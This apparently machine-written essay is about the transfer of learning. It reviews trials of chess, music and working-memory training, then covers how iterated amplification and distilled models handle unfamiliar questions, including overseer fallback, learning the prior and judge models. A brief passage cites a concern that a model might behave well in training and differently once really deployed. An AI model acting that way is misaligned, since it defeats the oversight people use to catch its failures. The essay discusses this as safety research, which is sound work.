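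The studies of varied examples suggest that developers should train the model on the same principle in many different settings, not just on more questions of one kind. It is uncertain whether the model would then learn the principle. People gained most when they compared the examples themselves, and training on questions and verdicts does not require a model to compare anything. However, learning a shared principle might still be the easiest way for the model to fit all the training examples.

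Developers could test this with a version of the radiation experiment, giving a distilled model unfamiliar questions with and without a hint that points to a relevant kind of training question. If the hint greatly improves its accuracy, the model has the knowledge but fails to apply it, so better subquestions would help. If the hint makes no difference, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and developers would need to train it on new questions.

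## Does training one demanding skill improve unrelated abilities?

Training one demanding skill probably doesn't improve unrelated abilities, or improves them too little to notice. People who practise chess, music or memory exercises get better at those activities and at closely related ones, but in well-controlled trials they gain almost nothing on tests of reasoning or school subjects. Some researchers still defend this kind of training, and they disagree with its critics about which comparison groups to use and whether it makes sense to average results from very different programmes.

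These trials test whether practice raises a person's general ability. They don't test whether a skill works on slightly new cases, which matters more for a distilled model, so they provide only indirect evidence about such models.

### Why people expect chess to help with maths

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability (Sala and Gobet, 2017, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*), and stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Musicians show a similar pattern. Supporters of chess in schools explain this by saying that the game exercises general abilities, including working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). On this view, a child who strengthens these abilities by playing chess should also do better in maths. The idea resembles formal discipline, with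 working memory in place of the old faculties.

The same pattern would appear if clever children were more likely to take up chess and keep playing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to teach chess to some children and not others, then compare them.

Interest in such experiments grew after 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who trained on a working-memory task did better on a test of fluid intelligence. Companies such as Cogmed and Lumosity sell training programmes based on the hope that practice on one task will improve other abilities.

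### Effect sizes and control groups

An effect size expresses the benefit of training in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare results from different tests:

effect size = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training

Suppose the trained group's average IQ rises from 100 to 106 and the control group's rises from 100 to 103. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the effect size is (6 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.2.

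A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group takes up another engaging activity, such as draughts if the trained group is learning chess. The trained group and the active control group both have something new to be excited about and a reason to expect improvement, so a difference between them is more likely to come from chess itself.

Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, makes the average published effect too high, especially when experiments are small. The typical cognitive training experiment has about 20 people per group, which gives researchers a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 to 14 IQ points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 175 people per group. A small experiment that finds a statistically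 significant gain has therefore probably overestimated it.

### Chess, music and working memory

Sala and Gobet ran three meta-analyses of experiments on children and young adolescents, one for each kind of training. The table gives the average effect size from each.

| Training and outcome | All studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, on cognitive and school tests | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
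| Music, on cognitive and school tests | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on cognitive and school tests | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Chess training had a larger effect than music or working-memory training, at 0.34 standard deviations (about 5 IQ points) overall and 0.38 for maths alone, but probably because its studies were the weakest. Almost none of them had an active control group. Music and working-memory training had many comparisons both with and without active controls, and against active controls their effects shrank to less than one IQ point.

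The last row shows that some benefits remain with active controls. Children who trained their working memory did clearly better on other memory tasks (near transfer) whichever control group the researchers used, but far transfer appeared only without active controls.

Even the gain on memory tasks may not mean that people's memories improved. Sala and Gobet later adopted a suggestion by Shipstead and colleagues that trainees instead learn how to do a particular family of tests. A larger working memory should help with reasoning and schoolwork, but the trials found no such benefit. Similarly, the runner SF's memory for digits did not extend to letters.

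### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments on one kind of training, giving more weight to the larger ones. A second-order meta-analysis averages the results of several meta-analyses. It also estimates how much those results would differ by chance alone, to judge whether any kind of training works better than the others.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, applied this method to 332 samples with 21,968 participants. Of these, 99 concerned near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks, and 233 concerned far transfer from working-memory training, video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks.

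| Samples included | Far transfer, uncorrected | Far transfer, corrected for publication bias | Near transfer, uncorrected | Near transfer, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Active controls only | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The far-transfer samples fell into ten groups by type of training and age or ability. Before any correction, the group averages ranged from 0.04 for video games in older adults to 0.19 for music in children. The variance between these averages was 0.0013, less than the roughly 0.0024 expected from chance alone, so Sala and colleagues concluded that there were no real differences between the groups.

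With active controls and after the correction, near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks had an effect size of 0.49 in typically developing children but only 0.14 in adults.

The correction for publication bias is the least reliable part of the analysis. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, some small studies with poor results are probably missing. Researchers can correct for this by fitting a line through the results to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. For action video games (fast games such as shooters), this method gave an estimate of −0.42, which would mean that playing them makes people much worse at cognitive tests. Sala and colleagues had assumed that training could not do harm, so they used other methods and chose the estimate closest to zero, −0.01. They acknowledge that such choices are partly arbitrary.

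The main conclusion does not depend much on the correction. With active controls, the average effect was already 0.04 before correction. Pooling all 134 of these samples directly gave 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The data are therefore consistent with a tiny benefit of at most about one IQ point.

There is much less evidence on chess than the overall total suggests. Eighteen of the 24 studies in Sala and Gobet's earlier chess meta-analysis did not meet the new inclusion criteria, for reasons such as having no test before the lessons or including children who had chosen to take part. Three newer studies brought the total to nine, and the chess effect fell from 0.34 to 0.13. Only three of these samples had active controls. Their average effect was 0.05, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25, which does not rule out a useful benefit.

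### Chess lessons in schools

The largest test of chess teaching took place in England in the 2013/14 school year. It involved 4,009 pupils at 100 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*. Children aged nine and ten had 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. The lessons ended in June 2014, and the final test was the national exams in June 2015, according to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of trials.

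*Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2017) found that chess lessons had no effect on children's attainment in maths, reading or science. The study randomly assigned classes to chess or ordinary lessons, so its result deserves far more weight than those of earlier small studies.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017) raised two objections in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*. Foley worked for Chess in Schools and Communities, the charity that gave the lessons, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the objections still need an answer.

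One objection is that the lessons might well have been too few to produce a gain that lasted a year. Earlier studies, which tested children soon after their lessons, suggested that 25 to 30 hours was about the minimum for a short-term gain. This is a fair point, and because the trial tested children a year later, it can't show whether they improved briefly. But a school that gives up 30 hours of other lessons would still want the benefit to last until the exams.

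The other objection is that the maths exam was too easy to show an improvement. The average mark was 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20, and about half the children scored above 75. A gain of 0.38 standard deviations, the average for maths in the earlier studies, would be 7 or 8 marks. Children near the top had no room to gain that much, but those who scored 75 or below did, so an easy exam would probably have hidden only part of such a gain.

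Effects are often small in large school trials. The researcher Hugues Lortie-Forgues told Schools Week that the average effect in trials by this funder was 0.06. Chess would have needed an unusually large effect to match the earlier studies.

The English trial had only a passive control group. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) describes two Italian experiments that had both passive and active controls. In one, 53 children had 25 hours of chess, 82 had 25 hours of draughts and 98 had only normal lessons. On a six-question maths test, after adjusting for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the draughts group 1.75 and the normal-lessons group 1.83. In the other, 52 children in three classes had 15 hours of either chess or the board game Go, or had ordinary lessons. The games replaced some maths and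 science. The adjusted averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for ordinary lessons.

The chess groups had no significant advantage in either experiment, but neither experiment can rule out a small effect, because the samples were modest and a test on which most children get only one or two questions right measures ability only crudely. In the draughts experiment, the researchers also assigned classes by convenience rather than at random.

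### Does averaging hide programmes that work?

Many researchers who study cognitive training think critics are wrong to ask whether it works in general. In a 2019 article, Green and 47 colleagues argued that each training programme will have its own pattern of effects. Averaging the effects of chess, music and memory exercises might then be like averaging the effects of all medicines, which would be little help in judging whether aspirin relieves headaches. Green and colleagues also argued that studies used such different methods that comparing them directly was difficult or impossible, and that funders should pay for larger and better ones.

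Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reply that researchers should test whether programmes differ before assuming that they do. They borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Every result came from a single true correlation of 0.33, with about 40 people per study, yet the correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56. The computer also assigned the organizations' characteristics at random, but 83 per cent of the studies in large organizations find a significant link, compared with 50 per cent in small ones. A reader who didn't know how the data were made could easily build a theory about the size of organizations to explain the difference.

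The second-order analysis found no real differences between kinds of training. This answers the medicine comparison fairly well for large benefits, but less well for small ones. Even chess, with its three samples, had a standard error of 0.10, so a programme with a true effect of 0.3 would probably have stood out. But if one programme has a true effect of 0.05 and the others have none, these data could not pick it out.

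Action video games are a likely candidate for training that improves unrelated abilities. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bediou, Shawn Green, Daphne Bavelier and colleagues estimated an effect size of 0.34 on perception, attention and thinking. Players must track several things at once and react quickly, and Bavelier and Green have proposed that they learn how to learn. If so, they should improve on many tasks.

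Sala and colleagues think 0.34 is too high, because the results in the 2018 paper were lopsided in the way publication bias would produce, and that paper's own corrections also suggest a lower figure. Gobet and Sala add that experiments by Green and Bavelier found much larger effects than everyone else's, probably because the original papers left out some results and presented others from overlapping groups of people as if the groups were separate. Critics documented these problems, and corrections followed. The best way to settle the matter would be a large experiment by a laboratory with no stake in the result.

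Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann are among those who defend music training. A good argument for it is that music and speech both require people to hear fine differences in sound, so learning music might help with language in a way that chess couldn't. This transfer would be nearer than the label "far" suggests, and an average over many kinds of test could hide it. Sala and Gobet's figures for children give this argument only limited support. Music training had a small effect on processing speech sounds (0.17) and none on literacy (−0.07). These figures include studies with passive controls, so even the 0.17 may be too high.

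### Which control group is fair?

An active control group can also make training look less effective than it is. If chess improves reasoning and music improves spatial skills, an experiment that compares them on a broad test might find no difference even though both work. Sala, Foley and Gobet acknowledge this problem. The English trial partly addresses it, because its control group did nothing special and the chess players still gained no advantage.

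Au and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice between passive and active controls matters little, because they found no meaningful difference in how the two kinds of control group performed. If they are right, critics have no good reason to discard the experiments with passive controls, which show larger benefits from training.

Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues combined meta-analyses that included some of the same experiments, left out everything after 2016, and mixed near transfer with far. The last point is probably the most important, because mixing the two would hide much of the control group's influence on far transfer. In the children's working-memory studies, the type of control group made almost no difference to near transfer (0.46 against 0.44) but a large proportional difference to far transfer (0.18 against 0.05).

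Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of a memory programme for older adults and found medium to large benefits in nearly all of them. The control groups in those studies often filled in questionnaires about their lives. Other laboratories found small benefits or none with the same programme. In one study whose control group did a demanding visual-search task, trainees improved a little on similar tasks and not at all on others.

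But excitement and expectation do not explain every result. For video games, Gobet and Sala found no sign that passive controls inflated the effect. For working-memory training, they estimated the inflation at 0.15 to 0.20 at most.

### Do some people benefit?

An average gain close to zero might include a few people who gain a lot. Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022) see near transfer as the route to far transfer. On this view, only people who first get better at memory tasks they haven't practised go on to reason better. A trial that averages everyone together would dilute their benefit with the results of people who didn't improve on those tasks.

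Gobet and Sala point out that people who improve most on the trained task may also improve most on reasoning even when training does nothing, so this correlation alone is not evidence of transfer. Someone who is alert and motivated on the day of the final tests will do better on all of them, and so appear to have improved on all of them. Researchers need a control group to distinguish this from a real training effect.

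They also argue that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and it would be absurd to think that memory exercises damage the mind. This argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. If one trainee in ten gained 0.3 and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.03, which is what the pooled trials with active controls found. The trials therefore don't rule out a small group who benefit, though they provide no positive evidence for one.

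A better test would produce near transfer on purpose and measure how far it spreads. One experiment that Gobet and Sala describe comes close. Researchers taught people a visualization strategy for the *n*-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item shown a given number of steps earlier. The strategy helped on some new versions of the task, which is near transfer, but not on working-memory tasks with a different structure.

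Gobet and Sala conclude that researchers should stop looking for far transfer and work on near transfer. They also reject theories, such as Taatgen's, in which general elements of skill carry over. Rejecting Taatgen's theory goes too far, because it predicts far transfer only where a new task can use the same strategy. They agree with him that researchers should build computer models of both the training and the test, and they would run trials only on training programmes that work in simulation.

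More recent work on sport supports the same conclusion. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024), an opinion article, discusses glasses that flicker to briefly block an athlete's view. Athletes who train with them get better at tests of vision and timing, but studies of play in ice hockey, badminton and football had mixed or negative results. The article also describes a study in which nine footballers trained with a commercial device. Their coaches rated them better than seven players in an active control group at passing, but not at dribbling or shooting. One favourable result could easily be luck in a study of 16 players and three skills.

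### General ability and slightly new cases

A child who has had 30 hours of chess lessons can play sensibly in positions she has never seen, since almost every game leads to new ones. The chess trials tested maths, reading and science rather than this ability, so a complete lack of improvement in those subjects is compatible with any level of skill in unfamiliar chess positions.

The same distinction applies to the model that learned about transit from questions on inland cities. The equivalent of a chess trial would test whether this training also made it better at, say, diagnosing illness. But developers who use it as a helper need to know whether it can estimate the cost of a tunnel under a harbour. If the training did not improve its medical answers, the model might or might not do well on harbour projects.

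The trials are also weak evidence about how far a model's training would spread to unrelated subjects. Sala and colleagues note that even years of school seem to raise general cognitive ability only modestly, so we should hardly expect a few weeks of exercises to do more. People in these trials had been using their memory and reasoning all their lives, whereas a model early in training has not, so it might gain more from any one subject. It may also train on a much wider mix of questions than a person who practises one game.

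*The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies of a commercial working-memory programme. Far transfer was close to zero. Near transfer was small to medium, and the gains were weaker on memory tasks that were not directly related to the trained ones. Since the benefit of practice in people can shrink even between one memory task and another, it is reasonable to check a distilled model on questions close to its training set as well as on distant ones.

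Developers could also borrow the active control group. Suppose a model gets better at port questions after training on the overseer's answers about inland cities. The improvement might come from those answers, or from extra training of any kind, which might teach the model to follow the question format. Developers could give a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated questions in the same format. If both copies improve equally on ports, the answers about inland cities did not cause the improvement.

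## Which tasks must the amplified overseer have handled, and what happens outside them?

During training, the amplified overseer has to handle every kind of question that people will later ask the distilled model, and every kind of subquestion those questions lead to, but not every individual question. In the 2018 experiments, distilled models did well on new questions of the kinds they had trained on, but the experiments did not test other kinds. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with questions outside the training range. All of them take extra computing or human time, and most work only if something first detects that a question is of a new kind.

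### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle came with a large set of facts, such as a map of one-way links between 64 points, and the model answered questions about those facts. In place of a human, a hand-written program split each question into simpler ones, sent them to the model and combined the replies. It could also look up single facts, such as whether a link runs from one point to another.

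| Puzzle | Example question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a card end up after 45 identical shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is x, given 64 definitions such as x = f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
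| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of all entries matching 0--1--, where a dash can be 0 or 1? | Ask with 0 for the first dash, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the true answers. The amplified models learned almost as fast, even though their training answers came from a system built from the models themselves. The amplified models used about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and to the second network, which imitates the program's part.

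The networks that learned from true answers needed tens of millions of them, while the amplified models needed only tens of thousands of worked breakdowns from the program. The smaller number would matter a great deal if people had to supply the breakdowns. Christiano and colleagues expect real tasks to need many more breakdowns than the puzzles did, and they acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real questions at all.

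Each puzzle came with a freshly generated set of facts. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 cards, so a model almost certainly never saw the same shuffle twice and could not have succeeded by remembering answers. It therefore learned something much more general than the rule for dialling Mary's number. A distilled model can answer questions the overseer never handled if they come from the same task distribution.

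The test puzzles, however, ranged in size from 8 to 64, just like the training puzzles. The experiments came closest to testing a new size during training. Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the size increased whenever the model could predict the overseer's answers with at least 85 per cent accuracy. After each increase, the model's accuracy on the largest puzzles dropped, then recovered with more training.

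Larger puzzles are harder, which explains some of each drop. But the accuracy that training restored had been missing only because the model had not yet practised at that size. The drop measures the model's first attempt at a new size. Measured by savings in later training, the smaller puzzles probably helped a good deal, because even networks that learned from true answers needed to start small to learn the puzzles in a reasonable time.

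### The coverage condition

Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to cover every subquestion the overseer asks, as well as the questions people care about. In their example, comparing two transit designs leads to questions about construction costs, which lead to questions about similar projects elsewhere, interest rates on debt and how to weigh present costs against future ones. A model trained only on comparing transit designs would have no practice answering these subquestions.

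The condition was easy to meet in the experiments because each puzzle breaks down into smaller puzzles of the same kind, so the developers only had to include the smaller sizes in the training set (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019, *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*). Real questions break down into questions from other fields, and the developers may not know which ones until they have watched overseers at work. They could record these subquestions and add them to the training set, but the subquestions may keep changing, since a person will ask a better helper different things.

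The mix of training questions also determines how the model divides its limited capacity among them. A subquestion that appears once in a million training questions is technically covered, but the model may still answer it badly.

### How a question about 45 shuffles depends on 22, 11, 5 and 2

The permutation puzzle shows why subquestions matter. A permutation is a rule for rearranging things, such as a fixed way of shuffling a pack of cards. Its 45th power is the result of repeating that shuffle 45 times. To find where a card ends up, the program splits 45 into 22 + 22 + 1. It queries the model for the card's position after 22 shuffles, queries it again for where a card starting from that position goes after another 22, and looks up the last shuffle.

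Suppose each shuffle of a five-card pack moves the card in position 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. After 22 shuffles, the card that started in position 1 is in position 5. Another 22 take it to position 4, and one more returns it to position 1.

The model has to learn about 22 shuffles in the same way, from questions about 11, which depend on questions about 5, which depend on questions about 2. The program can answer a question about 2 shuffles without the model, by looking up a single shuffle twice. So an answer about 45 shuffles relies on the model having already learned 22, 11, 5 and 2.

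Christiano and colleagues chose the training mix with this in mind. They first picked one of five ranges at random and then a power within it. The table compares their mix with one in which every power from 2 to 63 is equally likely.

| Powers | Share of questions in the experiment | Share if all powers were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 20% | 3% |
| 4–7 | 20% | 6% |
| 8–15 | 20% | 13% |
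| 16–31 | 20% | 26% |
| 32–63 | 20% | 52% |

Halving a power from one range always gives a power from the range below, so the model gets plenty of practice at every step of the chain. If all powers were equally likely, only 3 per cent of questions would concern powers 2 and 3, on which every other answer depends.

The next two cases are illustrations, not reported experimental results. First, suppose developers care only about powers 32 to 63 and train the model only on those. To work out power 45, the overseer asks the model about power 22, which the model has never seen. With 64 cards, a guess is right about one time in 64, so the overseer's answer will almost always be wrong, and the model then trains on it. More training will not help, because every power from 32 to 63 halves to one between 16 and 31, and the model never practises those.

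A network that learned from true answers could learn powers 32 to 63 directly, so it would not have this problem. In amplification, a gap in the subquestions can lead to wrong answers even on questions inside the training range.

In the second case, the model has trained properly on powers 2 to 63 and is asked about power 90. The overseer needs only power 45, applied twice, which the model has learned well. The distilled model on its own has no training on power 90. The experiments wrote powers in binary, where 90 has seven digits and no power up to 63 has more than six, so the model would have to handle a longer number than any in training.

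The distilled model might still succeed at larger powers, because it need not copy the overseer's steps. In the pack of five cards, every fifth shuffle restores the original order, so a model that had learned to look for such cycles could answer for power 90 as easily as for 45. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the method a model learns extends to larger powers.

### Widening the training range

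Developers can include more kinds of question in training from the start. This is part of the plan for the AI company Google DeepMind that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect that a model may behave poorly outside its training distribution even when there is a reliable way to tell good answers from bad, and their main response is to enlarge that distribution.

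They suggest two ways to choose the extra questions. In active learning, developers train the model on questions where it is unsure or where a mistake would matter most. In adversarial training, people or programs search for questions on which the model fails, then train it to answer them properly. Hubinger describes a version of adversarial training for amplification in which the overseer, helped by an earlier copy of the model, looks for inputs that make the new model behave catastrophically.

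Shah and colleagues cite work showing that the amount of data a model needs can grow exponentially with the size of the space of possible inputs. If cities differ in ten yes-or-no ways that affect transit costs, such as whether they have a harbour or stand on a hillside, there are 1,024 combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million. A model that learns how each feature affects transit costs won't need to see every combination, but developers can't be sure in advance that it will learn this.

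Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether repeated rounds of adversarial training eventually produce a reliable model or just remove one easily found type of failure after another. However wide the training range is, some questions will fall outside it. Training on powers up to 127 would cover power 90 but not power 200, and people can add harbours to the training set only if they think of them.

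### Going back to the slow procedure

Developers can also keep the amplified overseer available after training and use it for unfamiliar questions. Evans and colleagues expect the distilled model to make larger errors on questions unlike those it trained on. They propose having the distilled model answer every question first and running the slower amplified overseer when the model's confidence is low.

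Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and that the distilled model gets 40 per cent of these right while the overseer gets 90 per cent right. The distilled model alone would get 30 of the 50 wrong. Now suppose that a confidence check sends 40 of the 50 to the overseer, along with 45 familiar questions flagged by mistake. The overseer gets about 4 of its 40 unfamiliar questions wrong, and the distilled model gets about 6 of the remaining 10 wrong, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions fall from 30 to about 10. If the overseer's slow procedure takes ten calls to the model per question, the total is 1,850 calls, compared with 10,000 for using it on every question.

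This remedy suits questions that are new only in size, because the overseer can break them down until the pieces are small enough for the model. The table shows what would happen with the permutation puzzle if the model had trained on powers up to 63 and answered 98 per cent of those questions correctly. It assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the final answer wrong.

| Power | Levels of breakdown | Calls to the model | Chance that the answer is right |
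|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 90 | 1 | 2 | 96% |
| 180 | 2 | 4 | 92% |
| 360 | 3 | 8 | 85% |
| 720 | 4 | 16 | 72% |

The number of calls doubles with each level. Evans and colleagues give this exponential growth as a reason to distill, but they warn that it is not generally possible to compress a tree of calls into a single call. For example, a small network of a simple type can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers. Some tasks would therefore still need the slow procedure, even for questions inside the training range.

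Breaking a question down helps less when it is a new kind of question, as with the port city, because the subquestion about the harbour tunnel is also new to the model. Going back to the overseer helps only if breaking the question down further eventually leads to familiar subquestions.

The overseer may also have a weak point if developers have replaced the person in it with a network that imitates her. In the permutation puzzle, that network would have to halve 90 after seeing only powers up to 63. A person or the hand-written program could do this easily, but the network might not. Developers would therefore do better to call on a real person for unfamiliar questions. Hubinger describes an arrangement of this kind for training, in which the model stands in for the human more often when it is confident.

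Evans and colleagues outlined their proposal as a project for other researchers and were not working on it themselves.

### Continuing to train the model while people use it

A third remedy is to add questions that come up in use to the training set. If people start asking about port cities, the overseer answers some of these questions and the model trains on the answers, so its training range expands to cover what people ask. Shah and colleagues include such training after release among their main techniques. Some advocates of amplification have suggested that the distilled model itself could request more training answers from the overseer when it receives questions on a new subject.

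Even if this works, the model answers the first port questions before it has had any training on them, so someone may already have acted on a bad estimate. The remedy is therefore more useful for mistakes that people can undo than for ones that are hard to reverse, such as starting to dig a harbour tunnel.

Shah and colleagues expect careful oversight of every action to be too expensive for very powerful models, even during training and still more so in use. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a day, 100 of them about ports, and the overseer checks a random 1 per cent. It will see about one port question a day, so if the model needs a hundred examples to correct its cost estimates, collecting them will take more than three months. Choosing questions by how unfamiliar they look would be much faster, but developers would need a way to recognize the unfamiliar ones.

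The overseer's answers must also be better than the model's own. If the overseer also leaves out the harbour tunnel, continued training will only reinforce the mistake. To avoid this, developers would need outside information, such as an engineer's estimate or the actual cost of earlier tunnels.

### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano later proposed a different approach called learning the prior. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. When several rules fit the training data equally well, a network's design and training determine which one it follows, and this may not be the rule a person would find most plausible. Christiano wanted people's judgement to determine how a model applies what it has learned to new questions.

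Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the idea with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow. In the new photos, some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photos, but the second fails for huskies on grass. People would know at once that the first rule is more sensible.

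The method has four steps:

1. Search for a set of written notes on how to label the photos.
2. Score each set of notes by how plausible people find it and how well someone who follows it would label the training photos.
3. Give the best notes to people and ask them to label a sample of the new photos.
4. Train a model on those labels, so that it learns from photos of the kind it will have to judge.

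The score in the second step is

score of notes = log(plausibility of notes) + sum over training photos of log(probability that someone using the notes gives the correct label)

Suppose people give the wolf-like description a plausibility of 1 in 10 and the white-pixels rule 1 in a million. If both fit the training photos equally well, the wolf-like description scores higher. To match its score, the white-pixels rule would have to make the training labels 100,000 times as probable as the wolf-like description does.

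For transit questions, the notes might describe how soil, depth and water affect the cost of digging. People could check that against what they know about construction, apply it to port cities, and train the model on the results. The distilled model would then no longer have to generalize from inland cities to ports on its own.

Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because several parts are unsolved. Searching through long texts for the best notes is hard, and some knowledge is difficult to put into words. People identify dog breeds partly by unconscious pattern recognition, and a written guide to protein folding might be of little use to anyone. Barnes suggests replacing the notes with an annotated neural network, so that a person can see, for example, that a "husky detector" responds to snow. But someone would still have to check that the annotations describe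 what the network actually does.

Developers also need examples of the new questions, though not the answers, before they can train a model on them. The method helps when developers know that port questions are coming but have no reliable answers. It can't prepare a model for questions nobody expected.

For a large subject the notes could fill a library, so people would need helper models, trained by amplification or a similar method, to find and apply the relevant parts. In the online discussion of Christiano's proposal, a reader objected that these helpers are machine-learning models too. Helpers trained to assist with inland cities would themselves have to generalize to assist with ports, so the original problem would return.

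Christiano replied that nobody should train the helpers on the old questions and then use them on the new ones. Developers can train separate helpers for the new questions, or train one helper on both sets. The reader then asked why developers could not just run amplification on the new questions from the start. Christiano answered that a network trained in the usual way learns from all the old data, so a safer method that doesn't also learn from that data will give worse answers. The reader found this compelling but not decisive.

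The reply answers the objection, but it requires developers to build up the overseer's skill on the new questions, as they would if they widened the training range. The notes add a way to carry over what can be learned from the old data, in a form that people can inspect.

### Detecting that a question is new

The original method has no way of noticing unfamiliar questions, because it relies on the designer to have covered every kind beforehand. In the experiments, though, the program that replaced the human returned a question mark when the model's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path puzzle, for example, it did this if the starting point had no link to the point that the model gave as the first on the route. Christiano and colleagues found that the model easily learned to predict when the overseer would return a question mark.

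A distilled model can therefore learn to pass on an overseer's doubts, if the overseer has any. The check catches replies that contradict the facts or one another, but it misses a plausible cost estimate that omits the harbour tunnel.

Evans and colleagues rely on the model's confidence instead. They assume that developers can make it well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. But a model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and overconfident on new ones. Shah and colleagues note that a model becomes well calibrated automatically when it trains on the questions it will face with a suitable scoring method, but that language models are inconsistent at reporting their own uncertainty. Possible improvements they list include training several models to see whether they agree, checking whether a model's answers keep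 the same meaning when the question changes slightly, and reading signs of uncertainty from its internal activity.

Shah and colleagues assume less about generalization than the amplification proposal does. They doubt that any AI system will generalize perfectly to arbitrary questions, because every useful system has to favour some ways of extending its experience over others, and these are unlikely to match exactly what people want. So they propose that a cheaper AI system, called a judge, check the main model's answers and refer doubtful cases to more expensive oversight. Most cases the judge needs to catch will be rare or unlike the training data, so it has to be most reliable on the kinds of cases it has practised least.

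They also prefer other research to methods such as learning the prior. They are more hopeful about improving the feedback models train on than about understanding generalization well enough to rely on it. They would improve that feedback mainly through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers.

Critics in the online discussion doubted that checking answers during training is enough, even when the training questions come from the same pool as the questions in use. Suppose developers check 10,000 answers in training, and people later ask 100,000 questions. A model that gives a disastrous answer once in every 100,000 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without giving one (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90) and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that matching the training questions to the questions in use guarantees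 only that answers are good on average, and that developers need another way to deal with very rare failures. Shah and colleagues also worry that a model may behave well in training and differently once it has evidence that people are really using it.

How hard it is to detect a new question depends on how it differs from those in training. A one-line program can spot any power above 63 and send it to the overseer. If developers can sort questions into kinds, they can also look for kinds that are rare in the training set. But a question about a port city can use the same words and format as one about an inland city, and only someone who knows that harbours matter would see the difference. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that such shifts are inevitable in general settings. Plaut adds that researchers have widely studied how to detect them in tasks such as image classification,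 but less so in AI systems that take actions, where the safety risks are greatest.

Detecting a new question is also useful only if there is something safe to do next. A city council can wait a week while an overseer studies its transit plan. But Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall. Blocking the model's next action is not enough there, because something else has to steer.

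## How do game-playing networks trained on search results cope with unfamiliar positions?

Game-playing networks usually weaken gradually as positions become less like those in their training, and they rarely break the rules. The clearest exception to this gradual decline comes from Go, where researchers trained opponents to steer a superhuman program into positions it badly misjudged. The program lost nearly every game, and neither more search nor several rounds of retraining removed the weakness.

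### Expert iteration

Several strong programs learned by a method called expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed independently of the AlphaGo Zero team. It repeats four steps:

1. A neural network plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. In each position, a slow search tries out many continuations, using the network to choose which moves to explore, and settles on a move.
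3. Developers train the network to predict the search's moves.
4. The improved network guides the next round of search, which then finds better moves.

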